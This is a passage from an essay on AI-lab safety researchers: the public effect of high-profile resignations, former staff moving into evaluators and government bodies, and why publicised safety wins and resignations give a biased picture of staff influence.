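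Benton's account focuses more on what outsiders could do than on the companies' character. Benton would consider it a success just to keep AI progress at its current pace, and thinks companies would currently risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Benton wants the public to demand more disclosure about progress towards self-improving AI, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety policies, and independent checks that companies meet them.

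*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so Coxon gave him an occasion to press a view he already held.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Within days he published his September essay, which committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR access much like an employee's. The resignations may have affected the timing or strength of this commitment, but Anthropic was already working on something of the kind. By 2 September, almost a week before Coxon resigned, it had said that it would announce more about pacing in the coming weeks.

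The colleagues who stayed strengthened the effect considerably. Hubinger had managed Benton, who vouches that Hubinger sincerely believes the danger is high and was working on the problem long before there was money in it. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". It is harder for a company to describe a departing researcher as disgruntled when the people running its safety teams publicly agree with him and keep their jobs.

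If Marks is right about senior staff, the companies aren't short of worried people in powerful positions. Marks says they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In that case, sending another worried person into a lab, or promoting one already there, does nothing about the main obstacle. Benton's proposals, like Adler's, address that obstacle because they would apply to every company at once.

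The effect of these resignations on recruitment is unknown. A resignation seen by 100 million people could discourage many safety-motivated applicants, as Bengio called for in an open letter a month later. It could equally convince ambitious engineers that the technology is as powerful as the companies claim.

### From labs to evaluators and government

Several people have used what they learned at a lab in jobs that constrain labs. They include Benton, Jade Leung at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, who became the institute's chief scientist. Christiano became head of safety at the US equivalent in 2024. Beth Barnes founded METR, Adler co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, and Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy, started an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

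These moves support the argument that lab experience is useful elsewhere. An assessor who has worked on a training run knows what records a company keeps and which questions its staff would rather not answer. METR spent part of that autumn assessing Anthropic, where Benton had just worked. But a former employee may be assessing friends, which could make the assessment less impartial.

Nobody seems to have published a count of such moves. 80,000 Hours says there are "dozens of examples" of current and former employees of frontier companies using their position to shape the future of AI, but it doesn't say how many others tried and failed. The companies employ thousands of people, so even 50 cases would be a small share of staff, though possibly a much larger share of those who joined because of safety.

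It wouldn't be very difficult to count where safety staff go after leaving a lab. A researcher could use the names on published papers to list a lab's safety staff in, say, 2022, and look up where they are now. That would miss people who never published, but it would show whether former safety staff usually go to evaluators, government or another lab, as Leike did.

Even a good count wouldn't show that the lab job was necessary. Leung had helped lead research on AI governance at Oxford before she joined OpenAI, and might have reached a senior government post without working there. The people named here are mostly known for safety or policy work, so their careers are good evidence for taking that kind of lab job but give very little support for spending two years on pretraining to be useful to a regulator later.

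### Why successes and resignations both mislead

A company has good reason to announce safety decisions that make it look responsible, and little reason to announce that it overruled its safety team. The successes people hear about are therefore mostly ones that leaders were happy to publicise. Suppose that safety staff at a lab make 100 serious objections in a year and win ten of them. If the company publicises eight of the wins, and four of the 90 defeats become public because somebody resigns, outsiders will see eight wins in twelve cases and think that staff usually get their way, even though they win only a tenth of the time.

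The bias can also make staff look less influential than they are. Many useful changes, such as an extra week of testing or tighter limits on access to a model's weights, are too dull or too confidential to announce. Suppose instead that the staff win 60 of their 100 objections, but the company publicises only two of those wins, while eight of the 40 defeats lead to public resignations. Outsiders would see two wins and eight defeats, and conclude that joining a lab to influence it is hopeless.

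Staff who resign publicly are an unusual sample. They tend to have strong opinions, enough savings to manage without the job, and some confidence that people will listen. Others leave quietly for family reasons or a better offer, and some lose every argument and stay. For years OpenAI's exit agreements also kept former staff from criticising it, so the small number of complaints before 2024 is weak evidence of how content people were. Coxon's resignation got 28 times as many views as Leike's, by paddo's count, but that doesn't mean Anthropic treated its safety staff worse than OpenAI did.

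The evaluators now working inside the companies could collect better evidence. They could record each serious safety objection before anyone knows the outcome, then check six months later what the company did. They could publish the totals without the confidential details. The record would still leave out objections that staff never made because they expected to lose.
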